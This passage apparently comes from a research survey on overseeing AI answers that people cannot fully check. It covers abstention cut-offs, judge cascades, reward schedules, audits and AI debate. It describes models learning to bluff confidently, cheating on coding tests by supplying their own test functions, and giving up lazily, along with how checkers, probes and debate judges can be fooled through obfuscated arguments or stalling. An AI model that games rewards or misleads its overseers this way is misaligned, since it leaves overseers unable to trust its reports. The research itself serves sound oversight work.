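Cut-offs can still meet the target when the guarantee no longer holds. In *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, cut-offs chosen on one dataset and applied to another stayed within the target in 19 of 20 cases, because they had left a wide safety margin. Jung and colleagues chose cut-offs on the outputs of one set of chatbots, applied them to the outputs of others, and still met their target more than 90% of the time.

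Over-budget questions are harder because every held-out question has a known answer, which means somebody was able to settle it. A cut-off chosen on changes that an engineer could check in an hour therefore carries no guarantee for the 40,000-line change that was too large for her to check in that time. The company could pay for much longer reviews of a sample of large changes, but even a 10% limit on the error rate would require at least 29 such reviews.

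### Where to spend a check

Passes can still help the overseer choose what to check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 200 of the answers are wrong, and experts can review 50. If they choose 50 at random, they will find about 10 errors. If they review the 50 answers the model is least confident in, and half of those are wrong, they will find 25. Even with a perfect ranking, they would find only 50 errors and miss the other 150.

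Self-reported doubt may be a poor guide to which answers need review. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, choosing them at random left 95.0% of the errors unreviewed, and ranking by self-confidence left 94.9%. Ranking answers by how well they agreed with the source document left 90%, the best possible result.

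Park and colleagues also argue that an overseer should consider whether a reviewer could fix the error. When reviewers could check only 20% of the answers, ranking by both risk and fixability caught about as many errors as ranking by risk alone, but about 102 of the errors it caught were fixable from the evidence, compared with 43. It also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The errors were artificial and the researchers set the fixability scores by hand, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real work.

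### Cascades of AI judges

A cascade tries cheaper judges before experts. In the version Jung and colleagues tested, each judge compares two chatbot replies and picks the better one, and a verdict counts as right if it matches the human preference. The small model Mistral-7B judges first. If its confidence is below its cut-off, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 by the same rule. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the cascade gives no verdict.

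The judges' own confidence was much too high, so Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, each time with a different set of example human judgments, and averaged the results. On one benchmark this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10.

The table scales their results on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to 1,000 comparisons and adds a budget of 50 expert reviews. The target is for AI judges to agree with people on 85% of the cases the judges settle.

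| Method | Settled by AI judges | Passed on | Undecided after 50 reviews | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4 passes below 85% confidence | 952 | 48 | 0 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, cut-off from observed error rate | 609 | 391 | 341 | 54.4% |
| Cascade, cut-offs from upper limit | 632 | 368 | 318 | 91.0% |

The second method fits the expert budget almost exactly, but it almost never meets the target because GPT-4 is overconfident. The cascade meets the target about as often as its δ of 0.1 implies, but it sends the experts seven times as many cases as they can review. Mistral-7B settles about 150 cases and GPT-3.5 about 370. The remaining 480 or so go to GPT-4, which settles only about 110.

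The overseer can leave 318 cases undecided, pay for more reviews or accept more errors. At a target of 80% agreement, the cascade settled 79.1% of cases, which would still leave 159 undecided. Setting the cut-offs also took 500 comparisons that people had already judged, ten times the review budget. Collecting that many judgments is worthwhile only if she can reuse the cut-offs on many similar questions.

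The cascade seems to pass on the right cases. Human annotators agreed with one another less on the cases it passed on (81.5%) than on those it settled (90.2%). With one prompt per judge and a target of 80%, the cascade cost 21.5% as much as having GPT-4 judge everything. But with five prompts per judge and a target of 85%, it cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 call per case.

Later work tries to settle more cases at the same error rate. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows a judge the two replies in both orders and averages its preferences, so a judge that simply favours the first reply is counted as unsure. For a 10% error target, the calibration rule adds 0.9 for each accepted error and subtracts 0.1 for each accepted correct verdict, and the total must be −1 or lower. A hundred accepted verdicts may therefore include nine errors, whereas the upper-limit method with δ =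 0.1 would allow five. SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines, with an error rate just under 10%. But its guarantee is weaker because it limits the error rate on average over possible held-out samples, so an unlucky sample can still give a bad cut-off.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) ran the cascade with newer judges and a learned confidence score. With δ = 0.1, the cascade should have met its target in at least 90% of runs. It did so in 94.8% and 92.7% of runs on two datasets, but in only 79.2% and 51.6% on two others. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that when a judge chooses among more than two replies, higher confidence no longer reliably means better agreement with people. The paper restores this relationship by splitting the choice into two steps and calibrating each.

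A cascade never escalates a confident error, and more judges might not catch the error even if it did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by one automated judge. In at least 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. New information may help more than another opinion. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge first searches the web and passes the case to a person only if it is still unsure.

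### Passing part-way through reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can also pass before it finishes. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats a pass as an action the model can take at any token, the short unit of text it writes at each step. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and a pass earns a fixed reward r. Let V be the probability that the final answer will be right, given everything written so far. V is also the expected reward for continuing to the end, so the rule is to pass as soon as V falls below r.

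If passing earns r = 0.4, a model might begin a geometry problem with V, its average reward for finishing, at 0.55. A sensible first step raises V to 0.6, and then an algebra slip lowers it to 0.3. The model stops there because passing now earns more than finishing would on average. It applies the confidence threshold at every token instead of once.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if V is known exactly, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, but it can still make the model pass too early. Suppose V is 0.35, but one more line of working will move it to either 0.7 or zero, with equal probability. Under the rule, the model passes at once and earns 0.4. If it wrote the extra line before deciding, it would earn 0.7 half the time and 0.4 the other half, or 0.55 on average. The researchers recognise this value of waiting, and they prove the rule is the best possible only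 for a model that already answers as well as it can.

In practice nobody knows V, so they trained a small network to estimate it from the model's internal activations. They trained it on finished solutions, labelling every point in a solution by whether the final answer was right. They tested the rule on two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it declined to answer 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Qwen's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best method of that kind.

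Passing also saved computation. When the models passed on 10% of questions, they stopped on average less than halfway through the solutions they would have written. When they passed on 90%, they stopped within the first 15%. Passing before writing anything saves more, and the rule kept 63–86% of that saving at the 10% pass rate and 92–95% at the 90% rate.

A model that answers only a few questions can be highly accurate on them and still give far fewer correct answers overall. On 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would get about 160 right and 840 wrong by answering everything. If it declined 900 of them, it would get 64 right and 36 wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the 900 declined problems.

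*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two cut-offs during reasoning. The model answers early if its confidence is high enough and gives up if it is not rising fast enough. The method chooses both cut-offs on held-out questions to meet a target error rate, so the guarantee again depends on new questions being of the same kind. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) does not need held-out questions. It accumulates evidence from changes in a signal during reasoning, such as the stability of the model's provisional answer. This can limit how often random movement in the signal triggers a stop, but not how often the answer is wrong.

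Lee and colleagues compared the methods on four mathematics benchmarks. Full-length reasoning got 72.6% right. With half the tokens, their method got 57.4% right and the best version of Conformal Thinking got 44.1%. When the methods could stop early to answer but not to give up, the scores were closer, at 56.7% and 54.5%.

Reported savings can also exclude the extra tokens that models generate while testing whether to stop. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, audited ten methods and counted these tokens. They also found that stopping at random points changed answers from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, more often than ordinary randomness in the model's output would explain.

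The fixed reward r represents the value of the fallback, either a stronger model or a human expert. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting r vary, because a problem that the model has nearly solved may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence. A limited review budget is another reason to vary it. If experts can review only 50 cases, a fixed r would still reward the model for each question it passes on after the 50th, even though nobody will review it.

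## Paying for a report that the overseer cannot check

A fixed reward for reporting that a question is over budget has to be higher than the model's expected reward for bluffing on such questions, but low enough that the model still answers the questions that the overseer can check. Sometimes no single reward meets both conditions.

### One reward for every pass

The example below is an illustration, not a published result. An accepted answer earns 1 point, a rejected one loses λ, and a pass earns s. The engineer correctly judges answers to questions within her budget, and the model answers these questions correctly with probability p. When a question is over budget, she accepts a confident answer with probability q, whether or not it is true. The model can distinguish the two kinds of question but the engineer cannot, so she has to give the same s for every pass.

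She wants the model to answer the questions within her budget and pass on the rest. That is the model's best policy only if

q − λ(1 − q) < s < p − λ(1 − p).

The left side is the average score for a bluff on an over-budget question, and the right side is the average score for an honest attempt at a question within budget. A value of s can fit between them only if q is below p, so the engineer must accept answers she cannot check at a lower rate than the model gets checkable questions right. The gap between the two sides is (1 + λ)(p − q), so raising the penalty λ widens an existing gap but cannot create one.

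With λ = 1 and p = 0.8, an honest attempt averages 0.6 points:

| Acceptance rate q | Average score for a bluff | Values of s that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | between −0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | between 0 and 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | none |

In the last row, a compromise such as s = 0.7 fails on both kinds of question. The model bluffs on the over-budget questions because a bluff averages 0.8, and it passes on the questions it could have answered because an attempt averages only 0.6.

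If the engineer always recognised an answer she could not check, she could reject all such answers and reduce q to zero. A high q means she often thinks she has checked an answer when she has not, like the human judges who accepted wrong programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Debate is one way to lower q, because a second model is rewarded for pointing out what she missed.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a related condition for training with an unreliable checker. Training makes wrong answers more common if the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and less common if the reverse is true. Ordinary weak test suites are usually more likely to accept right answers, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which found that wrong programs did not take a growing share of the reward in any of its three groups of runs. On over-budget questions, the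 engineer is equally likely to accept true and false answers, so her verdicts give the model no information about which answer is true. Training on those verdicts can still make the model answer instead of passing.

### Audits with a larger budget

The engineer cannot tell from her own records how many bluffs she has accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with a checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. It proves that the complete training record, with every question, answer, verdict and update, would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. A monitor that reads only this record therefore cannot detect whether it contains accepted errors, and a correction based only on the record cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of right answers. More verdicts from the same checker do not help, so the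 overseer needs information from another source.

She can get it from audits. Suppose a team with a month to spend re-examines a random share a of the over-budget answers and always finds the truth, and half of the bluffs turn out to be right. With q = 0.9, a bluff now earns its point with probability

0.9(1 − a) + 0.5a = 0.9 − 0.4a.

This probability is below p = 0.8 only if a, the share of answers audited, is more than a quarter. Auditing half of the answers lowers it to 0.7, and any s between 0.4 and 0.6 then works. A company with 1,000 over-budget reviews a year would need more than 250 month-long audits to get below 0.8.

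The engineer can reduce the number of audits in two ways. First, she should audit only answers she has accepted, because auditing a rejected answer can only help a model whose bluff happened to be right. She then needs to audit just over a fifth of all cases. Second, she can increase the penalty for a bluff that an audit catches. If the model loses 5 points instead of 1, random audits of just over 7% of cases are enough. But a model that had good grounds for its answer and was wrong would lose the same 5 points, so a large penalty also discourages honest answers.

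*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits of this kind during training. In one of its two tasks, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote programs for LeetCode problems. A quick check accepted any program that passed its tests, but the model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the checker ran. Each training run began with a model that already cheated in 24% of its answers. An accepted program earned 3.5 points, and one that compiled but failed earned 0.5. The researchers could run the real tests on about a third of the accepted programs. A caught cheat scored −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as an accepted program was above it.

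When the researchers audited single answers at random, the model cheated about as often as it did with no audits. By the last ten of 40 training steps, it was cheating in 46–56% of its answers with random audits and 53% without. The rewards help explain this, because a cheat with a one-in-three chance of an audit still earned about 1.5 points on average, while an honest failure earned 0.5.

The same fine and audit rate stopped nearly all cheating within about ten steps when the researchers began their audits with the problems where the fewest of the model's 16 answers had passed, instead of choosing at random. An accepted answer scores 2.8 points above its group's average if it is the only one accepted, but only 0.75 above if twelve were accepted, so catching a cheat changes the training step most when few other answers have passed. This method also used about half as many audits as random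 selection, because the audit budget was a share of the accepted answers and fell as cheating disappeared.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of audits. If a caught cheat scored 0.5, like any other failure, a group of caught cheats and other failures would all score the same and produce no training signal, while cheats in unaudited groups would still be rewarded. With this milder penalty, auditing the groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%. Auditing 20% of accepted answers was enough in both runs at that rate, but 10% was enough only when the researchers also enlarged the corrections.

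Li and colleagues' real tests were cheap and reliable, which month-long audits of payment software would not be. Their model also had no option to decline a problem. Cheating on LeetCode fell without a detectable rise in correct programs, so the model seems to have replaced cheating mostly with failed attempts. Honestly declining might have been a better response to many of those problems.

### Effort and lazy passes

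So far the model has known for free which questions are over budget. Suppose instead that it has to spend c points of effort on every question to find this out and to work out an answer if there is one. (The reward might include a charge for computation, for example.) Let f be the share of questions within budget. With λ = 1 and p = 0.8 as before, the honest policy averages

0.6f + s(1 − f) − c,

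while a model that passes on everything without reading it earns s. Honest work pays more only if s is below 0.6 − c/f.

If c = 0.1 and half of the questions are within budget, s has to be below 0.4. At s = 0.5, the idle model would earn 0.5 points per question and the honest one 0.45. The limit on s falls as fewer questions are within budget. If only one in ten is, s has to be below −0.4. But if q is 0.5, a bluff averages 0 points, so s also has to be above 0, and no value of s meets both conditions.

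Training can settle on lazy passes even without a penalty for effort. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0, and walking to a safe square near the start earned a fixed reward in between. Every maze had a route to the goal. When the safe square earned 0.4, two standard training methods taught the network within a few training steps to walk there every time. In further tests with one of these methods, the network almost never chose the safe square when it earned 0.1, and always chose it at every tested reward of 0.3 or more.

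The network learned a useful policy when the safe reward was below its current rate of success. An overseer could therefore start with a small safe reward s and raise it as the model improves. Arora and colleagues explain that the collapse happens because a network that nearly always makes the safe choice produces almost no successes for training to reinforce. Their method changes the training objective so that the push toward success does not fade as successes become rare, and it did better than adjusting the reward.

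Another option is to audit the passes. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) analyses experts who care about their reputation for competence. In the model, some questions are unanswerable. A competent expert can recognise these, but an incompetent one learns nothing about any question. If the client later checks only whether each answer was right, a competent expert who faces an unanswerable question is in the same position as an incompetent one, and both do better to guess than to admit ignorance. If the client instead learns whether the question was answerable, a competent expert can safely say "I don't know", because anyone who answered an unanswerable question will be exposed.

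For the code review, this suggests auditing whether a question was really over budget. In the case above with s = 0.5, an idle model averaged 0.5 and an honest one 0.45. If auditors examine a fifth of the passes and give −1 to each one made on a checkable question, the idle model's average falls to 0.35, while the honest model's stays at 0.45. However, Backus and Little assume that the client finds out for certain whether the question was answerable, while auditors who find no short way to check the code may have missed one.

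### A sure reward against a checked one

Bottman and Oblomkov tested what happens when an unchecked verdict competes with one that a program checks. Their main task used Datalog, a simple logic language. A problem might give the facts A and B, a rule that A and B together imply C, and a rule that C implies D. The model has to decide whether D follows, as it does here. If the second rule were instead that F implies D, and F could not be derived, D would not follow. The actual problems had 20 such statements.

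The model could certify that a statement follows by writing out the steps, or that it does not follow by listing everything that does. An automatic checker could verify both kinds of certificate, but the researchers gave a reward of b = 0.6 for "it follows" without a valid proof, to imitate the verdict that a program is correct. A valid certificate for "it does not follow" earned r, and an invalid one earned nothing. When the statement did not follow, the model could bluff that it did and always earn b, or make an honest attempt and earn r with probability p, the share of its certificates that the checker accepted before this training began.

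An honest attempt therefore averages pr, and the simplest prediction is that honesty survives when pr is greater than b, or in other words when

pr/b > 1.

For example, the model had p = 0.77 on problems with proofs two levels deep. With r = 0.62, an honest attempt averaged 0.48 points and a bluff earned 0.6, so pr/b was 0.8 and training favoured the bluff. With r = 0.97 the ratio is 1.25, which favours honesty.

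Bottman and Oblomkov tested values of pr/b above and below 1 in seven settings: four with Datalog, two with the code models described earlier, and one with grade-school mathematics, where the sure reward was for passing. They counted a run as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict at least 60% of the time at the end, and as collapsed if it did so at most 20% of the time. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Most runs with pr/b below 1 did, but some survived.

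The mathematics runs also show how the comparison applies to over-budget reports. If an overseer gives a reward of s for any such report without checking it, that reward is certain, like b. Honest attempts at checkable questions must then earn more than s on average, or the model will learn to decline those questions too.

### The race below the line

Runs slightly below the line could recover because the checker rewarded only valid certificates, so the model got better at writing them and pr rose during training. But each training step also made attempts less common. Bottman and Oblomkov call these two effects a race. The model becomes honest again if its success rate passes b/r while it still makes enough attempts to learn from. If the attempts run out first, the collapse is permanent.

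They ran the easier Datalog task four times with pr/b starting at 0.95. Each model's honesty fell to a low of between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps. The models' success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.07. One of two runs at 0.93 survived, and every run at 0.80 collapsed.

Control runs support this explanation. In these runs, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but writing better certificates did not increase it. The researchers paired each of nine checked runs below the line with a lottery run. All nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived, two ended between the limits and two collapsed. In the four checked runs at 0.95, certificates written at the end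 of training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. About 11 of those points came from better certificates and about 1 from the model attempting easier problems.

When overseers reward a random sample of reports without reading them, they lose accuracy and also give the model no incentive to stop bluffing. Even if the average reward is right at the start, the model can't increase its reward by writing better reports.

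### The early dip and the ceiling

Runs slightly above the line often became less honest before they recovered. The model sees correct programs as well as buggy ones, and on the correct programs the right verdict is "correct". Learning to give that verdict there also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs, where it is a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov's more exact condition for a training step to increase honesty is

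p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. The extra term κ measures the pull from the correct programs relative to that from the buggy ones. It shrinks as the model more consistently gives the right verdict on the correct programs.

On the code tasks, this meant that pr/b had to reach about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start of training. At 1.25, the share of buggy programs that one code model called buggy fell from 66% to zero by step 30, then rose to 39% by the end of training at step 100. Someone who stopped the run at step 30 would have concluded that the reward taught bluffing. When the researchers trained the same model only on buggy programs, the share didn't dip and reached 92% by step 10. But by step 30 the model also called every correct program buggy.

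The same spillover limits how large the reward for honesty can be. If the reward for catching bugs is too high, the push toward "buggy" becomes stronger than the push toward "correct" from the correct programs. Measurements on the two code models before training put this limit at a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both models still called correct programs correct about as often as before training, but at 3 they did so only about half the time. On code, the limit is so close to the level at which the early dip disappears that almost no reward avoids both problems.

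### Generous, then cut

Bottman and Oblomkov based a reward schedule on the race and the dip. An overseer first gives a large reward for honest verdicts while the checker runs, so that the model improves and settles its verdicts on the other problems. She cuts the reward once the trained model's own success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower level.

They tested this on the harder Datalog task, with proofs three levels deep. They first trained a model for 200 steps, rewarding only valid certificates, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to payments that gave the improved model a ratio of 1.07 but would have given the original model 0.92. In three runs, the improved model was at least 67% honest at every evaluation and ended at 78–82%. In three other runs, which trained the original model with the same payments from the start, honesty fell to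 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

The checker also mattered during the generous phase. On the easier task, a model trained under the lottery in that phase did not improve its certificates. After the cut, its honesty rate fell to 29% before recovering to 83%, while the rate for a model trained under the checker stayed at 89% or higher. Each result comes from a single run.

The schedule is harder to use for over-budget reports, because its first phase depends on a certificate that a program can check. An overseer could at least train a model to give good certificates on questions within her budget before she starts rewarding passes. This training would raise p, which leaves more room for s. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this combination.

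### What the collapsed models still represented

The classifier mentioned earlier was a linear probe fitted on the easier Datalog task. The researchers applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given a random statement that followed and a random one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

However, an overseer could not have used the old probe unchanged as a lie detector. Training had moved the scores of the underivable statements toward those of the derivable ones, so with its original cut-off the probe classified 55–98% of the underivable statements as derivable, in agreement with the model's bluffs. To find a new cut-off, the overseer would need some questions with known answers, but the answers to over-budget questions are unknown.

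### How far these results carry

Bottman and Oblomkov's models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems, and most runs lasted at most 200 training steps. Each code setting had only one run per reward level. The researchers had hidden tests that could have checked the verdict "correct" but chose not to use them in the reward, so they only simulated an uncheckable verdict.

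The basic comparison should generalize to larger models better than the particular numbers do. If training reinforces whichever answers score above the group's average, a sure reward of b will beat an honest attempt whose expected reward is less than b, whatever the model's size. The race, the dip and the ceiling depend on how quickly a model improves and how much its verdicts on different problems affect one another, and nobody has measured those for much larger models in this setting. The training method also matters. Many implementations divide each group's scores by their spread. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would have moved the threshold on the easier Datalog task from a ratio of 1 to about 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

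A more basic difference from the code review is that an honest verdict there came with a certificate, so p could be measured and success rewarded. An over-budget report has no such certificate, and a larger reward cannot make the model better at proving the report true.

### Paying without verifying the answer

For some questions, an overseer can pay for a true answer without being able to verify it. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) studies a weak verifier who buys answers from a far more powerful prover that seeks only to maximise its expected payment. The aim is a payment rule under which the true answer earns the most, even though the verifier never confirms it.

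Their main example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A formula with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n possible assignments, which soon becomes too many to try. The prover states a count y. The verifier picks one assignment at random and tests whether it makes the formula true. It then pays the prover with the Brier score, treating y/2^n as the prover's stated probability that the test would succeed. The true probability is the true count divided by 2^n. Since the Brier score rewards honest probabilities, the prover's expected payment is highest when it states the true count, even though the verifier tests only one assignment out of perhaps a trillion.

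The engineer could use the same idea to learn what share of 10,000 possible inputs crash the payment software. The model states a share, she runs one input at random, and she pays by the Brier score. But this score penalizes small errors very little. In Azar and Micali's version, stating Y when the true share is P lowers the model's score by 2(Y − P)² on average. If exactly one of the 10,000 inputs causes a crash, a model that claims none do loses an average of two hundred-millionths of a point, even though that input may expose the security flaw she cares about.

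The size of this loss matters because finding the right answer has a cost. *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) uses "reward gap" to mean the smallest expected loss from always giving a wrong answer. If the gap is smaller than the cost of finding the right answer, a prover nets more by skipping the work. On a single question, the verifier can fix this by multiplying all the payments by a large enough number, if she can afford it.

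That fix fails when there are many questions. Campanelli and Gennaro consider a prover who has to count the ones in a string of n bits. Counting takes n steps and earns at most 2 points under the Brier payment. Stating a random number takes one step and earns about 1.33 points on average when n is large. With strings of 100 bits, an honest prover earns at most 2 points in 100 steps, while a guesser answers 100 questions in the same time and earns about 133. Multiplying the payments raises both totals by the same factor, so guessing still earns more.

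A model that answers thousands of questions on a fixed amount of computation faces a similar choice. To remove the incentive, Campanelli and Gennaro require that a prover gain at most a negligible amount by spreading the computation for one honest answer over many answers that each take less work. This holds if a prover who does a quarter of the work gets at most about a quarter of the honest reward.

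One protocol that can meet this condition has the prover write down the result of each step of a calculation in storage that it cannot alter afterwards. The verifier checks one step at random and pays only if it is correct. A prover who writes down a quarter of the steps gets paid at most a quarter of the time. This works if writing down the steps is most of the work. If computing them is most of the work, a prover may be able to guess some results without computing them, so Campanelli and Gennaro also assume that a prover who does only part of the work has little chance of guessing the right answer. They note that this requires many possible answers. The verdict on the code change has only two, clean or flawed, so a model that never opens the files can be right half the time.

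## Debates that end without a settled answer

An engineer who cannot check an answer herself can have a second model argue against it. The debate must end within her oversight budget, so she has to decide how to reward the debaters if time runs out before either has refuted the other. A debater that is likely to lose will steer toward whichever ending carries the smallest penalty.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

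Barnes and colleagues began with free-form debates, in which the dishonest side could ignore questions and steer the judge away from its weak points. They replaced these with debates that follow explicit rules. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and object to the other side's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

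Their example is a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight, but the dishonest debater claims nine. To support this, it claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. To support that, it claims two of the five are from 6 to 10. The judge now has to check only those five numbers, and finds one prime, 7.

The dishonest debater might reply that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, which is also prime. To stop debaters from changing what they meant, the rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater from when it made the statement, before it knew which claim would be attacked. If the copy says the range includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice, and if it says the range excludes 5, the claim is false.

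If an argument has about a million steps and each round halves the part in dispute, the judge has only one step left to check after 20 rounds. But the honest debater has to know which half contains the error. If it picks a half at random each time, it will reach a single error about once in a million debates. Under these rules, an argument counts as correct if nobody can show a flaw in it.

### An error that neither debater can find

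In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated argument problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says that it does. It runs a test that can recognise such numbers without finding their factors, and it offers a proof that the test is always right. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

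1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so they know at least one of the two claims is false. Neither knows which, because the dishonest debater chose X to make the claims look equally likely. If the honest debater could always tell which claim to challenge, it could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times, but neither debater can factor it.

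The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of the steps must be wrong without being able to identify it. In both cases, the judge hears one side say that every step holds and the other say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Any step she checks will be right if it comes from the honest proof, and almost always right if it comes from the dishonest argument.

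A judge needs a debate because she cannot check every step of the arguments herself. Suppose each argument has a million steps and the dishonest one contains a single error. If she checks 50 steps at random, she has a 1-in-20,000 chance of finding it, so 50 correct steps are almost no evidence about which argument she is reading.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could point out that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so the opponent's failure to find an error is evidence that the proof is correct. They worry more about cases where the two arguments are of the same kind, and note that mathematicians have believed some wrong proofs for years.

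They also give a recipe for hiding an error in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first is false. The debater can defend each claim by splitting it again. For "A", it picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these new claims is false, and if A is true, both are true. After 20 rounds of splitting, the argument has about a million claims. Only one is false, and every claim is equally likely to be the false one.

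### Debates about physics

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They used questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. New rules closed off several dishonest tactics, but debaters could still use obfuscated arguments.

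Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed the distances had to be equal without friction, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the flaw.

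Barnes and Christiano later reported that, as far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. In the examples they wrote out, they saw no easy way to find the flaw except by reading every claim.

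Honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. At the points where the judge would have to decide, the widest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

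Such small differences also make scoring difficult. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever debater gave the true outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 points less.

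An honest expert cannot always offer a shorter argument, because knowledge she gained from many examples may be hard to put into a few steps. She could try to convince the judge that any flaw in her argument would be easy to find, so that her opponent's failure to find one counts in her favour. But she may know this only from experience, which she can't show the judge either.

This evidence consists of arguments that the researchers built themselves. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so this work does not show how often such an argument would succeed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described ways to avoid the problem as an area of active research.

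### Running out the clock

The simplest way to end a stalemate is for the judge to pick the side that looks right when time runs out. The debater whom the judge initially favours then has an incentive to delay.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show that a debater can stall without lying. In their model, two debaters take turns revealing true facts about the world. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on each fact but will hear only a fixed number of them. Suppose one fact would seem to rule out the right answer and another would cancel that effect, and both are so unlikely that the judge ignores them at first. When the dishonest debater reveals the first fact, her belief in the right answer drops to zero. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal the second, which only restores the judge's earlier belief.

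In the code review, one debater might point out that the payment software calls a library with a known security hole. The honest debater then has to show that the company has patched its copy. If each such point takes three statements to answer and each debater has only five, the honest debater will run out of statements before fully answering two points.

Kovařík and Carey also describe unstable debates, where the outcome stays uncertain until the end. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of switches are on and 0 otherwise, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. The judge's belief stays at 0.5 until she has seen every switch. In the model, a debater gains by giving an answer closer to her final belief than its opponent's. If the true answer is 1 and she ends at 0.5, a debater that answered 1 loses half a point to one that answered 0.5. Unless one debater has enough turns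 to reveal all the switches by itself, both do best to answer 0.5.

Kovařík and Carey count that answer as an error. An overseer who has no time to see all the switches might find it useful, since it correctly predicts that the debate will leave her undecided. But a debater can make this prediction from the rules alone, so the reward does not encourage it to investigate the switches.

If the switches are rarely on, the judge is instead confident after every statement that no others are on. Each new switch revealed to be on then reverses her belief, so the last speaker wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the debaters' scores depend heavily on who speaks first, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

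### A draw worth zero

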